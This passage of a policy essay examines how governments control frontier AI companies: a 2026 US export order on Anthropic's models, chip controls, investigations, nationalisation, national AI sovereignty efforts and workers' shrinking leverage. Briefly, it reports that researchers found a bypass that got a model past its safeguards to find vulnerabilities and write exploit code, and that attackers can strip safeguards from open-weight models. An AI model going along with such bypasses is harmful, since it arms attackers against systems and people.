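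The Commerce Department's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without any new general rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing regulation also lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

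Mayer Brown considers the order unprecedented in several ways:

- The department treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Earlier rules had covered model weights.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not clearly have this power.
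- It demanded a licence for every foreign person in the world, although the regulation it cited concerns particular countries.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. But courts take time to decide such questions, and the restriction did not last long.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, after two weeks, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, and most Fable 5 users were without the model for 19. Press reports described a freeze of two or three weeks.

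Amazon's researchers had found the bypass that prompted the order. It led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same, and that this was ordinary defensive work. If so, the restriction prevented very little harm, since an attacker could have used one of those models instead. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, but it named the other models it tested, so outsiders could try to repeat the tests. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

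Even so, Anthropic made concessions. It trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and computing capacity for official testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

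The government had thus used its power to stop a release as leverage to obtain concessions that it had no clear power to demand. This worked better than the February ultimatum, probably because every day of the restriction hurt Anthropic's main business, and because the concessions did not require the company to abandon a principle. Other companies noticed, and on 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials, although no law required it to do so.

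Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process, and it objected that the June order had no such process. Anthropic would benefit from predictable rules, but so would its customers, who lost access to the models without warning.

An order of this kind works only on a company that keeps its model on its own servers and is subject to American law. This order could not have recalled an open-weight model or applied to Moonshot. It also could not separate foreigners from Americans, although that was its stated purpose.

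### Controls on chips

A government can still hinder a company outside its jurisdiction by cutting off the chips it needs. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. American companies design most of these chips, and the controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

For several years the controls had a large gap, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for their advanced AI chips. The rule may have a firmer legal basis than the June letter, which treated the use of a model as an export, because chips are physical goods that the Commerce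 Department has long controlled.

The new rule could do a lot of damage to Chinese developers. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas Nvidia chips entirely. If its next release came six months late and closed models kept improving, Moonshot's lag behind them could grow from about three months to nine before shrinking again. That would make open-weight models a worse alternative, which would slightly increase the American companies' leverage over their customers.

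Chip controls are poor evidence that the state can control frontier companies in general. They constrain Moonshot and cost Nvidia sales, but they help OpenAI and Anthropic by holding back their competitors. They also don't remove the chips that Chinese companies already own, and they give China a stronger reason to make its own.

Export controls give the US government leverage over chipmakers. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. Nvidia accepted this unusual condition even though it was among the most valuable companies in the world, which supports Drezner's side of the argument.

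### Investigations

Investigators can demand documents and testimony, which could make governments less dependent on what companies choose to tell them. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted records of safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

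A subpoena is stronger than the voluntary agreements that give government testers access to models, because a court can enforce it. But it mostly gives officials information about the past, such as what a company knew about an incident, and it can't give them the company's next model to test. The commission's power here is also limited to unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that told its customers the truth about a dangerous product might have little to fear. If the commission finds a violation, it can seek orders that change the company's behavior, though these cases often take years.

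Investigations can burden companies before any wrongdoing is proven. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant expense and changes to how it designs its models. This gives a government some leverage even over a company that has done nothing wrong. Whether that is welcome depends on what the government wants.

### Nationalisation

Taking over a frontier company would give the state its model weights, computers and records. This option is the strongest counterargument to the claim that companies have escaped government control, but it would require a law. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. With that authority, the government has taken over larger industries. It ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920 and paid their owners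 for their use. The Constitution requires fair compensation for property that the government takes. Compensating the owners of a frontier company would be very expensive, but the federal government could borrow enough to do it.

People who favour nationalisation can cite most of the problems in the previous sections as reasons for it. Officials would no longer have to wait for a company to tell them about a break-in or a discovery in cryptography. They would decide which models to release, and voters could remove them for deciding badly. A single public project could protect its weights with the secrecy of a weapons programme, and would not have to rush its safety tests to keep up with a competitor. It would also remove the danger that Cotra describes.

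The main argument against nationalisation is that it would replace that danger with a bigger one by putting the strongest AI directly under the head of government, where nonplus saw most of the risk. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in February because it was a separate company with its own lawyers. Staff at a government laboratory could resign, but the laboratory would do the work with whoever stayed. A public monopoly would also end the competition that now lets customers switch suppliers, and it would leave the government to judge its own safety record.

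The state might also get less than it paid for. It cannot compel researchers to stay, and well-known researchers can easily raise money for a new company, as Jeff Dean's departure from Google showed. Foreign customers would have more reason to avoid an American model if the American government owned it. These problems would shrink if AI did most of the research, because the weights and computers would then matter more than the staff.

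Partial measures avoid some of the problems of full ownership. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which gives officials influence and some of the profits without making them run the business. The government's power over releases since June 2026 has a similar effect and attracts less public scrutiny than a purchase would. For a government that mainly wants early access and a veto, full ownership adds cost and responsibility for little extra control. The case for full ownership becomes stronger if one company pulls far ahead, but a takeover may also be harder by then.

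### China's control of its companies

The Chinese government can force AI companies to do more without asking a legislature or a court. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering many generative AI services to the public. State-backed investors also hold stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, with special rights such as a board seat.

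Officials can also give informal instructions. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's Cyberspace Administration had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. American law allowed the sale, and several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, but their suppliers were reportedly soon told to stop work. The government wanted the companies to use Chinese chips instead.

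Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic also began with an announcement rather than a legal process. But Anthropic sued ten days later, and Lin suspended the ban on 26 March, less than a month after Hegseth announced it. The American state had as much force available as the Chinese one, but Anthropic could ask a court to stop officials from using it, while Alibaba had no comparable way to challenge the regulator.

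The Chinese government has also had trouble getting companies to achieve what it wants. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, officials encouraged the company to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The chips kept causing technical problems that officials couldn't fix. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model, and the release was delayed.

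China's leaders want Chinese AI companies to be able to compete with American ones, which limits how harshly the government can treat them. They have also allowed DeepSeek, Moonshot and others to publish their models' weights, which spreads Chinese technology abroad. Beijing could forbid Moonshot to publish its next model, but it could not take back the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

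## Countries without frontier AI companies

The US and Chinese governments can give orders to frontier AI companies because the companies' staff and computers are within their reach. Almost every other government is mainly a customer. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Tony Blair Institute, estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. Only 32 countries have any data centres that specialise in AI.

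Countries that are customers of a foreign AI company need that company to keep supplying its model and that company's government to keep allowing it.

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned the world's middle powers that if they were not "at the table" they would be on the menu. In AI, a middle power is a country with significant diplomatic or economic influence but no frontier company of its own. In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) replies that private companies were already at the table. The stronger evidence for this is that AI companies now do work in place of intelligence agencies, such as disrupting foreign hackers who misuse their models. Newman also points out that Nvidia's stock market value lies between the annual GDPs of Japan and Germany, but such comparisons are a poor measure of power.

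In *Sovereignty by Download*, an essay for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Rohozinski worries more about the American government. It can use export controls and sanctions to change what American companies may sell abroad, and the CLOUD Act gives it legal authority to demand data that those companies store in other countries.

Competition between companies protects a customer against only one of these dangers. A customer can switch from one American supplier to another, but the American government could give both the same order. The customer would then have to use an open-weight model.

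Woodward and Rogoyski also note that frontier companies earn a growing share of their revenue outside the United States, so they lose money if they cut off foreign customers. But in June 2026 a US government order overrode Anthropic's commercial interest within hours. The order bound Anthropic itself, so customers who had bought Fable 5 through a big cloud platform lost it at the same time as everyone else, and a second cloud company would not have helped them. French President Emmanuel Macron warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

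### When a hospital network loses its model

Suppose an American company has to switch off a frontier model that a cyber defence team uses to protect a country's hospitals. The team has been using the model to investigate suspicious activity, rank the software that most needs patching, and search the hospitals' own programs for unknown vulnerabilities.

The hospitals stay open, and their firewalls and ordinary antivirus software keep working. But the model's unfinished jobs stop, and the team has to investigate incidents by hand. Companies that monitor networks for clients say AI has cut an investigation from hours to minutes, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If the team handles 20 incidents a day, the work takes a little over three hours at ten minutes each with the model. At three hours each without it, the same work takes 60 hours, which is a full day for seven or eight people.

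The team could replace the model in several ways. The times below are rough, and they depend mostly on what the team prepared beforehand.

| Replacement | Time needed | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same company | Hours | A wider order would remove this model too |
| A rival American company's model | Days with a contract in place, otherwise weeks or months | The same government could block it |
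| An open-weight model already running on national machines | Hours, if the team has practised the switch | Weaker at advanced hacking tasks |
| An open-weight model with no machines ready | Months, or days on rented machines | The team must find chips or trust a cloud company |

Most of the team's work does not need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski say weaker models can do tasks such as sorting logs, writing rules to detect intruders, ranking patches and reviewing code. The search for unknown vulnerabilities would probably suffer most, because that is where open-weight models are furthest behind closed ones.

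Attackers may not lose any access to AI, because they can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model or use a closed one through an account that hides their nationality. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, at about £65 per attempt. But the AI-run attacks seen so far mostly exploited unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think a country with little money would almost certainly gain more protection by fixing these weaknesses than by training a model.

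Most Fable 5 users were without the model for 19 days. During that time, a team with a tested fallback would have kept investigating, but more slowly, while a team that had let its analysts go because the model did their job would have had nobody to investigate.

### Techno-blocs

Governments can try to secure their supply of AI by joining what Weymouth calls a techno-bloc, a selective alliance of states and companies that coordinates control over chips, computing capacity and models. States offer cheap energy, capital, looser regulation or access to their markets. Companies offer chips, data centres and models in return for customers, resources and more predictable rules. A state can belong to several blocs at once, and Singapore deals with both American and Chinese suppliers to spread its risk.

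The agreement that the United States and the United Arab Emirates made in May 2025 is a clear example. That January, the outgoing Biden administration had issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to advanced chips, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and the UAE was among the many in between, whose imports the rule would have capped. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May before its main obligations took effect, and dealt with the UAE directly. Weymouth and Woodward and Rogoyski describe these terms:

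- The UAE gained access to Nvidia's leading chips.
- It agreed to adopt American technology security standards and to limit its cooperation with China.
- It offered to finance infrastructure and supply cheap energy for AI.
- American cloud companies and the Emirati company G42 would run a large campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts.

Weymouth explains techno-blocs as an attempt by states to contain or co-opt powerful companies. The Emirati agreement fits this explanation only partly, because Nvidia was eager to sell to the UAE and the American government was the obstacle. The UAE made its main concessions to Washington in return for permission to buy, so the agreement did more to manage the country's dependence on the American government than its dependence on a company.

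The UAE also gained some bargaining power, because American companies with data centres in Abu Dhabi will need its electricity and permits. But the UAE will need American consent again whenever it wants newer chips.

China builds its own bloc by selling partner countries packages that can include cloud services, fibre-optic cables, surveillance systems and software for government offices. Weymouth cites a study that found 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. The European Union has few leading companies to offer, so it uses access to its market to gain influence instead. Any company that sells AI systems in the EU must obey the EU's AI Act, wherever the company is based.

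Blocs deliberately exclude their rivals, as the American bloc excludes China, but they also leave out countries that have nothing their members want. A poor country with expensive electricity and a small market cannot buy its way in as the UAE did. Weymouth fears that dominant companies will extract data from such countries while paying little tax and employing few people. Kenya is trying to avoid this by using its geothermal power to attract a data centre campus with foreign partners.

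### What each strategy costs

A country can also try to rely less on foreign suppliers. The dollar figures below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, whose figures for the cheaper options are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The figure for pooling is the European Commission's estimate for one of its planned data centres.

| Strategy | Approximate cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus $3–5 billion for a cluster | Imported chips and scarce researchers |
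| Adapt an open-weight model to national needs | Less than $10 million per model | The original developer, for better versions |
| Run models on national hardware | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chipmakers and model developers |
| Pool resources with neighbours | At least €4–5 billion per large site, shared | Chipmakers and the neighbours' agreement |
| Negotiate access guarantees | Little money, but political concessions | The company and its government |

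A country that trained a frontier model would soon have to pay for a more expensive one to keep up. Matching the performance of an older model is much cheaper. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost $50 million to train in 2023 would cost about $2 million to match in 2026, even without cheaper hardware. Switzerland took a similar approach in September 2025 with Apertus, a fully open model that it trained on its national supercomputer in more than 1,000 languages. Such a model can serve languages that large companies neglect, but it does not replace a frontier model in cyber defence.

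Britain is among the best-placed of these countries, but even it is not trying to match the frontier. DeepMind began in London but belongs to Google's parent company. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain can buy domestic capacity to run and test models, but not continued access to American ones.

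A foreign company cannot switch off a model that a country runs on its own hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. The cluster price in the table implies $30,000–50,000 per chip, so 64 would cost roughly $2–3 million. A national service would need many such groups of chips to handle all its users at once, and staff to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a website that offers a model for download can close as easily as a paid service.

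Many of the best open-weight models, which governments can download and run themselves, are Chinese. Rohozinski notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 briefly led a ranking of open-weight models in April 2026, and that researchers in Montreal trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 20 African languages. Such models appeal to other governments because they can run them under their own laws, without trusting an American company whose terms an American president might change.

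But the user of a Chinese model depends on a Chinese company, and on Beijing, for the next version. Chinese rules may also have shaped the model's answers in ways that are hard to detect. Rohozinski warns that a government gives up some of its statecraft if it uses an American model to assess its exposure to American sanctions, and sees the same danger in relying on a Chinese model to assess supply chains.

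The US government can also affect whether Chinese open-weight models are a good alternative. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering restrictions on them. A country that runs such a model on an American company's cloud might then lose access to both American models and its Chinese fallback because of decisions by the US government. Rohozinski argues that every tightening of American chip controls strengthens the case for DeepSeek. This is probably true politically, but the controls also make Chinese models worse.

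Access guarantees would try to make dependence on foreign AI companies safer without ending it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments ask for published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access ends. But governments may not believe these promises in a crisis. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service afterwards. European governments, most of them American allies, paid for their own system, Galileo, because they could not be sure of GPS. A guarantee for AI may be even less credible, because the supplier is a private company with obligations to its shareholders and creditors.

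### The EU's gigafactories

The largest attempt to pool resources is the European Union's plan for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres for training and running advanced models. The motive is dependence on American companies, according to a Commission report described in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). The five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American, and the Commission thinks relying on them puts critical services at risk of interruption.

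On 30 July 2026, the EU opened bidding for several AI gigafactories. Public authorities are to provide about €10 billion and private investors about €20 billion. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have signed up to buy computing time jointly. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU, which runs the scheme, says officials will choose the winners in early 2027 and expect the sites to start work within 18 months.

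The EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories is large by European standards but small by American ones. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that each site would be roughly four times as powerful as the largest data centres now running in the EU. *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 chips at four sites and 100,000 at three, or 600,000 in total. A single site belonging to the American company SpaceXAI already has about 550,000. The whole €30 billion, or about $34 billion, is less than 5% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 alone. Clusters of 100,000 chips are normal for frontier work in 2026 and will probably look modest by the time the gigafactories open in 2028.

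Much of the public money for the EU's AI gigafactories is uncertain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU promises to buy computing time later instead of paying for construction. It will spend up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, or €510 million for a site with €3 billion of equipment, and member states must at least match the EU's contribution. Investors have to finance the site in advance and find other customers for the remaining capacity. The EU has so far committed only €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on a budget that member states have not yet agreed.

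Investors have been slow to respond. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December because it had received none. Companies often submit large bids in the last few days, so the lack of early bids is limited evidence of failure. But the Commission probably would not have moved the deadline if it had expected enough bids in time.

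### Whether these programmes reduce dependence

Sovereignty programmes may mostly replace one form of dependence with another. The Sovereign AI Index, published by the American think tank Center for a New American Security, found a foreign partner in about 70% of the national projects it tracked, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The think tank concluded that countries that build data centres to escape American clouds mostly become exposed to a different part of the American supply chain. Song and colleagues warn of "sovereignty as a service", in which technology companies sell local clouds and hardware that look independent but deepen the customer's dependence.

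The gigafactories fit this reading quite well. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the bidders. Open Future points out that American cloud companies may also become major customers of the gigafactories, and that their services there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Some of the new capacity could therefore serve the companies the EU wants to rely on less.

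Rohozinski, by contrast, argues that countries that do not build their own AI capacity will depend on providers that can raise prices or cut off access. On this view, even an inferior national system restores some bargaining power, because the government can refuse a bad offer and use its own system instead.

A national AI programme that replaces dependence on a hosted foreign model with dependence on foreign chips can still be worth paying for, because losing access to chips does harm more slowly. A foreign government can cut off a hosted model in an afternoon. If it bans chip exports instead, the chips a country already has keep working, usually for several years, though the country gradually falls behind. That gives the country's government time to negotiate, find another supplier or wait for US policy to change.

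This advantage largely disappears if an American company operates the machines, because the company would have to obey an American order wherever the machines were located. Part of the Abu Dhabi campus has this weakness, and so would any gigafactory capacity that American cloud companies rent for their own services. A much smaller cluster with local staff and stored model weights may give a country more protection for its money if the goal is to keep hospitals and other essential services running.

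Song and colleagues recommend that countries gain bargaining power in a different way, by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain rather than trying to own all of it. They also urge governments to secure access to foreign frontier models. That advice deserves some suspicion, because the Tony Blair Institute has received large donations from Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the cloud company Oracle, which sells such access. The Dutch company ASML is a good example of an indispensable supplier, because TSMC needs its machines to make the most advanced chips. Europe could threaten to withhold these machines if Washington cut off its access to AI. But withholding them would also endanger the supply of chips for Europe's own data centres, and the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, has so far coordinated its controls with the United States.

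## What citizens and workers stand to lose or gain

The Netherlands has some influence over larger countries because they need ASML's machines. Similarly, citizens have influence over their own government partly because it needs their work, taxes and, in some countries, military service. If AI replaced enough of these contributions, a government would need its citizens less.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions on their side. People have explicit control through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicit control because economies and states cannot run without them. A German coup in March 1920 shows how much implicit control can matter. Right-wing troops took Berlin, the army would not defend the elected government, and ministers fled. Millions of workers then went on strike, many civil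 servants refused to take orders, and the coup collapsed within days.

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose this power without anyone seizing it, unlike in the coups that Davidson and colleagues examined. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, governments do the same in tax offices and armies, and any that hold back fall behind their competitors.

A government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would solve the problem, because the state would then get its revenue from AI and have less reason to represent its citizens. Citizens would also depend more on the state, which in Emerson's terms would give it more power over them.

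*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) puts more weight on incentives. Governments build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive workers pay more tax, and companies pay high salaries for skills they cannot easily find. If AI could do nearly every job, neither governments nor companies would get much return from investing in people. Drago and Laine accept that parents may still want human teachers, but ask why a state would keep paying for schools.

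*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a real gap, because as millions lost their jobs, people would probably strike, protest or vote for a government that promised to slow AI down, while employers still needed many of them.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine model this future on the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing what its people produce. By their figures, Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its state revenue from oil. Rentier states often neglect their citizens, but there are important exceptions.

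Norway found its oil in 1969, after more than sixty years as a stable independent democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Botswana held its first democratic elections before independence in 1966, and geologists found its diamonds a year later. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. In both countries, people could already dismiss their leaders when the money arrived. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

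Norway is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because only about 30% of its state revenue comes from oil and the government still needs people to work and pay tax. Kuwait is a closer match, since oil provides around 90% of its government's revenue. Kuwaitis have elected a parliament since 1963, and its members could question ministers and block laws. But the emir has been able to suspend it, in 1976, in 1986 and again in May 2024, this time for up to four years.

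Some rulers who do not depend on taxes still spend money on their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea made far slower progress. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine discuss, argue that threats of revolt push some autocrats to build welfare states. Oman's welfare state gave citizens clinics but no power to remove the sultan. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolts less threatening.

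Researchers disagree about how much oil itself is to blame. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some from 1800 onwards, and found no general tendency for resource income to make them less democratic. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* argues that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for comparing them to prove much.

AI also differs from oil in two ways. First, oil states sell mostly to foreigners, while AI companies sell to businesses whose customers live largely on wages. If wages collapsed, many of those businesses would lose their customers. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and rich people could trade among themselves, which is possible but would require a very different economy. The second difference favours their argument, because AI might replace soldiers and officials, whereas oil can only pay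 for them, so even an oil-rich ruler needs people who will obey.

*The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) presents a model in which the most capable states are those that must keep competing with a strong civil society, rather than those that dominate it. If this holds, a government that no longer had to bargain with its citizens would eventually become worse at governing. But some rulers would accept that, and AI might make up for the lost competence.

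### What a tax strike could withhold

A simple budget shows how citizens' leverage could shrink. Suppose a state collects 100 a year, of which 80 comes from taxes on wages. AI then takes over much of the work, and the state still collects 100, but only 20 comes from wages. If some wage earners stop paying, and they pay average amounts, the loss is:

revenue lost = revenue from wages × share of wage earners who stop paying

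| Wage earners who stop paying | Loss when wages provide 80 | Loss when wages provide 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 2 |
| 25% | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 |
| 100% | 80 | 20 |

In the first state, a strike by a quarter of the workforce can cost the government a fifth of its revenue. Every worker in the second state would have to strike to cause the same loss, and the government could probably borrow enough to outlast them.

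Employers usually deduct income tax from wages, so a tax strike would in practice mean stopping work. That makes the difference between the two states larger than in the table, because a general strike in the first state would also cut company profits and sales, and the taxes on them. In the second state, AI would keep most businesses running.

Some of the workers' lost leverage could pass to companies. Suppose three AI companies each pay 20 to the second state. Each provides as much revenue as all the workers together, and can threaten to build its next data centre abroad. However, the government can respond more effectively to such a threat than to a strike, because it can seize and run a data centre but cannot make strikers willing to work.

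Rich countries are still much closer to the first case. The US federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income tax and payroll taxes, although part of the income tax falls on investments. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. They suggest watching whether governments' sources of revenue come to resemble those of oil states. This test is useful because officials already publish the figures, but it could miss armies or police forces replacing people, which might happen long before tax revenue shifted.

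### Wages and jobs in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's output. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of this income.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working. The three-point gap between the two figures therefore does not mean that the labour share fell by that much in one quarter.

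Both measures are at record lows, but the decline began long before today's AI. The bureau's measure was 63.9% in early 2000, as Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers*. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, the growth of a few very profitable companies, and older kinds of automation.

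AI may be adding to the decline in labour's share of income without replacing many workers. When a chipmaker earns record profits from the AI boom, that share falls even if nobody loses a job. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first.

The labour share is also an imperfect measure of workers' leverage. Dockworkers earn a tiny fraction of the value of the goods they unload, yet they can close a port by striking. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues depends on whether the port could run without them, which income statistics do not measure.

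In March 2026, Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but they did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs. A 2025 study of payroll records by Stanford economists found a stronger effect, with employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations falling by 13% relative to less exposed ones.

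AI's effect is hard to separate from other causes in such data, because interest rates rose over the same period and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Anthropic also has an interest in what its economists find. Both studies describe the effects of models much weaker than those on sale at the end of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how many workers employers will need in two years. They are evidence that workers had barely begun to lose leverage when the data were collected, and that the loss may start with people who have not yet found their first job.

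### Who gains inside Anthropic

Some workers have gained enormously from AI. Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading. The company had about 5,300 employees. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, its amended filing lists about 1.8 billion employee stock options, with an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. An option is worth the share price minus what its holder must pay, so at the closing price:

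- the options were worth 1.8 billion × ($97.17 − $2.91), or about $170 billion
- the other awards were worth 1.1 billion × $97.17, or about $107 billion

The $277 billion total fits Cameron's figure of over $270 billion. Compton (2026), *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives $232 billion, which is close to what the same awards were worth at $83. Dividing either total by 5,300 would give a misleading average, since former employees hold some of the equity and early staff hold far more than recent hires.

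*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven controlling co-founders own about 240 million shares each. At the closing price, each stake was worth about $23 billion, and the seven together about $163 billion. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with nearly $5 billion. Almost all of this wealth is on paper. *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the amount the founders received from the listing at nearly $2 billion.

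Cameron gives Anthropic's value at the close as $1.27 trillion, down from a peak of over $2 trillion. That closing value is widely reported, but it is lower than the filing suggests. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all, worth about $1.65 trillion at the close. The $1.27 trillion figure may leave out options and other shares that Anthropic has yet to issue.

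Steven Rattner, a former adviser to President Obama, calculated that Anthropic's founders and employees held $433 billion that day, slightly more than the combined net worth of the poorest third of American households. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) points out that the comparison reversed the next day, when the shares fell 8.5%. The comparison is also a little misleading because net worth subtracts debts, so a new doctor with student loans can count as poorer than someone with no income and no debts. But the inequality is real. By the Federal Reserve's figures, the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of American wealth in the second quarter of 2026, before the listing, and the poorer half held 2.3%.

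Ordinary savers can share in AI companies' profits. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reports that index funds and workplace pension plans could soon hold Anthropic's shares. But the gains depend on how much people have saved, and those with no savings would gain nothing this way. If Anthropic made up 2% of a fund, someone with $50,000 in the fund would own $1,000 of Anthropic.

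Control of Anthropic is even more concentrated than its ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
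| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic's Class F is a single share whose votes the founders keep even if they give away nearly all their other shares. It lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic warns public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Even Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, is outside the controlling group, as Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

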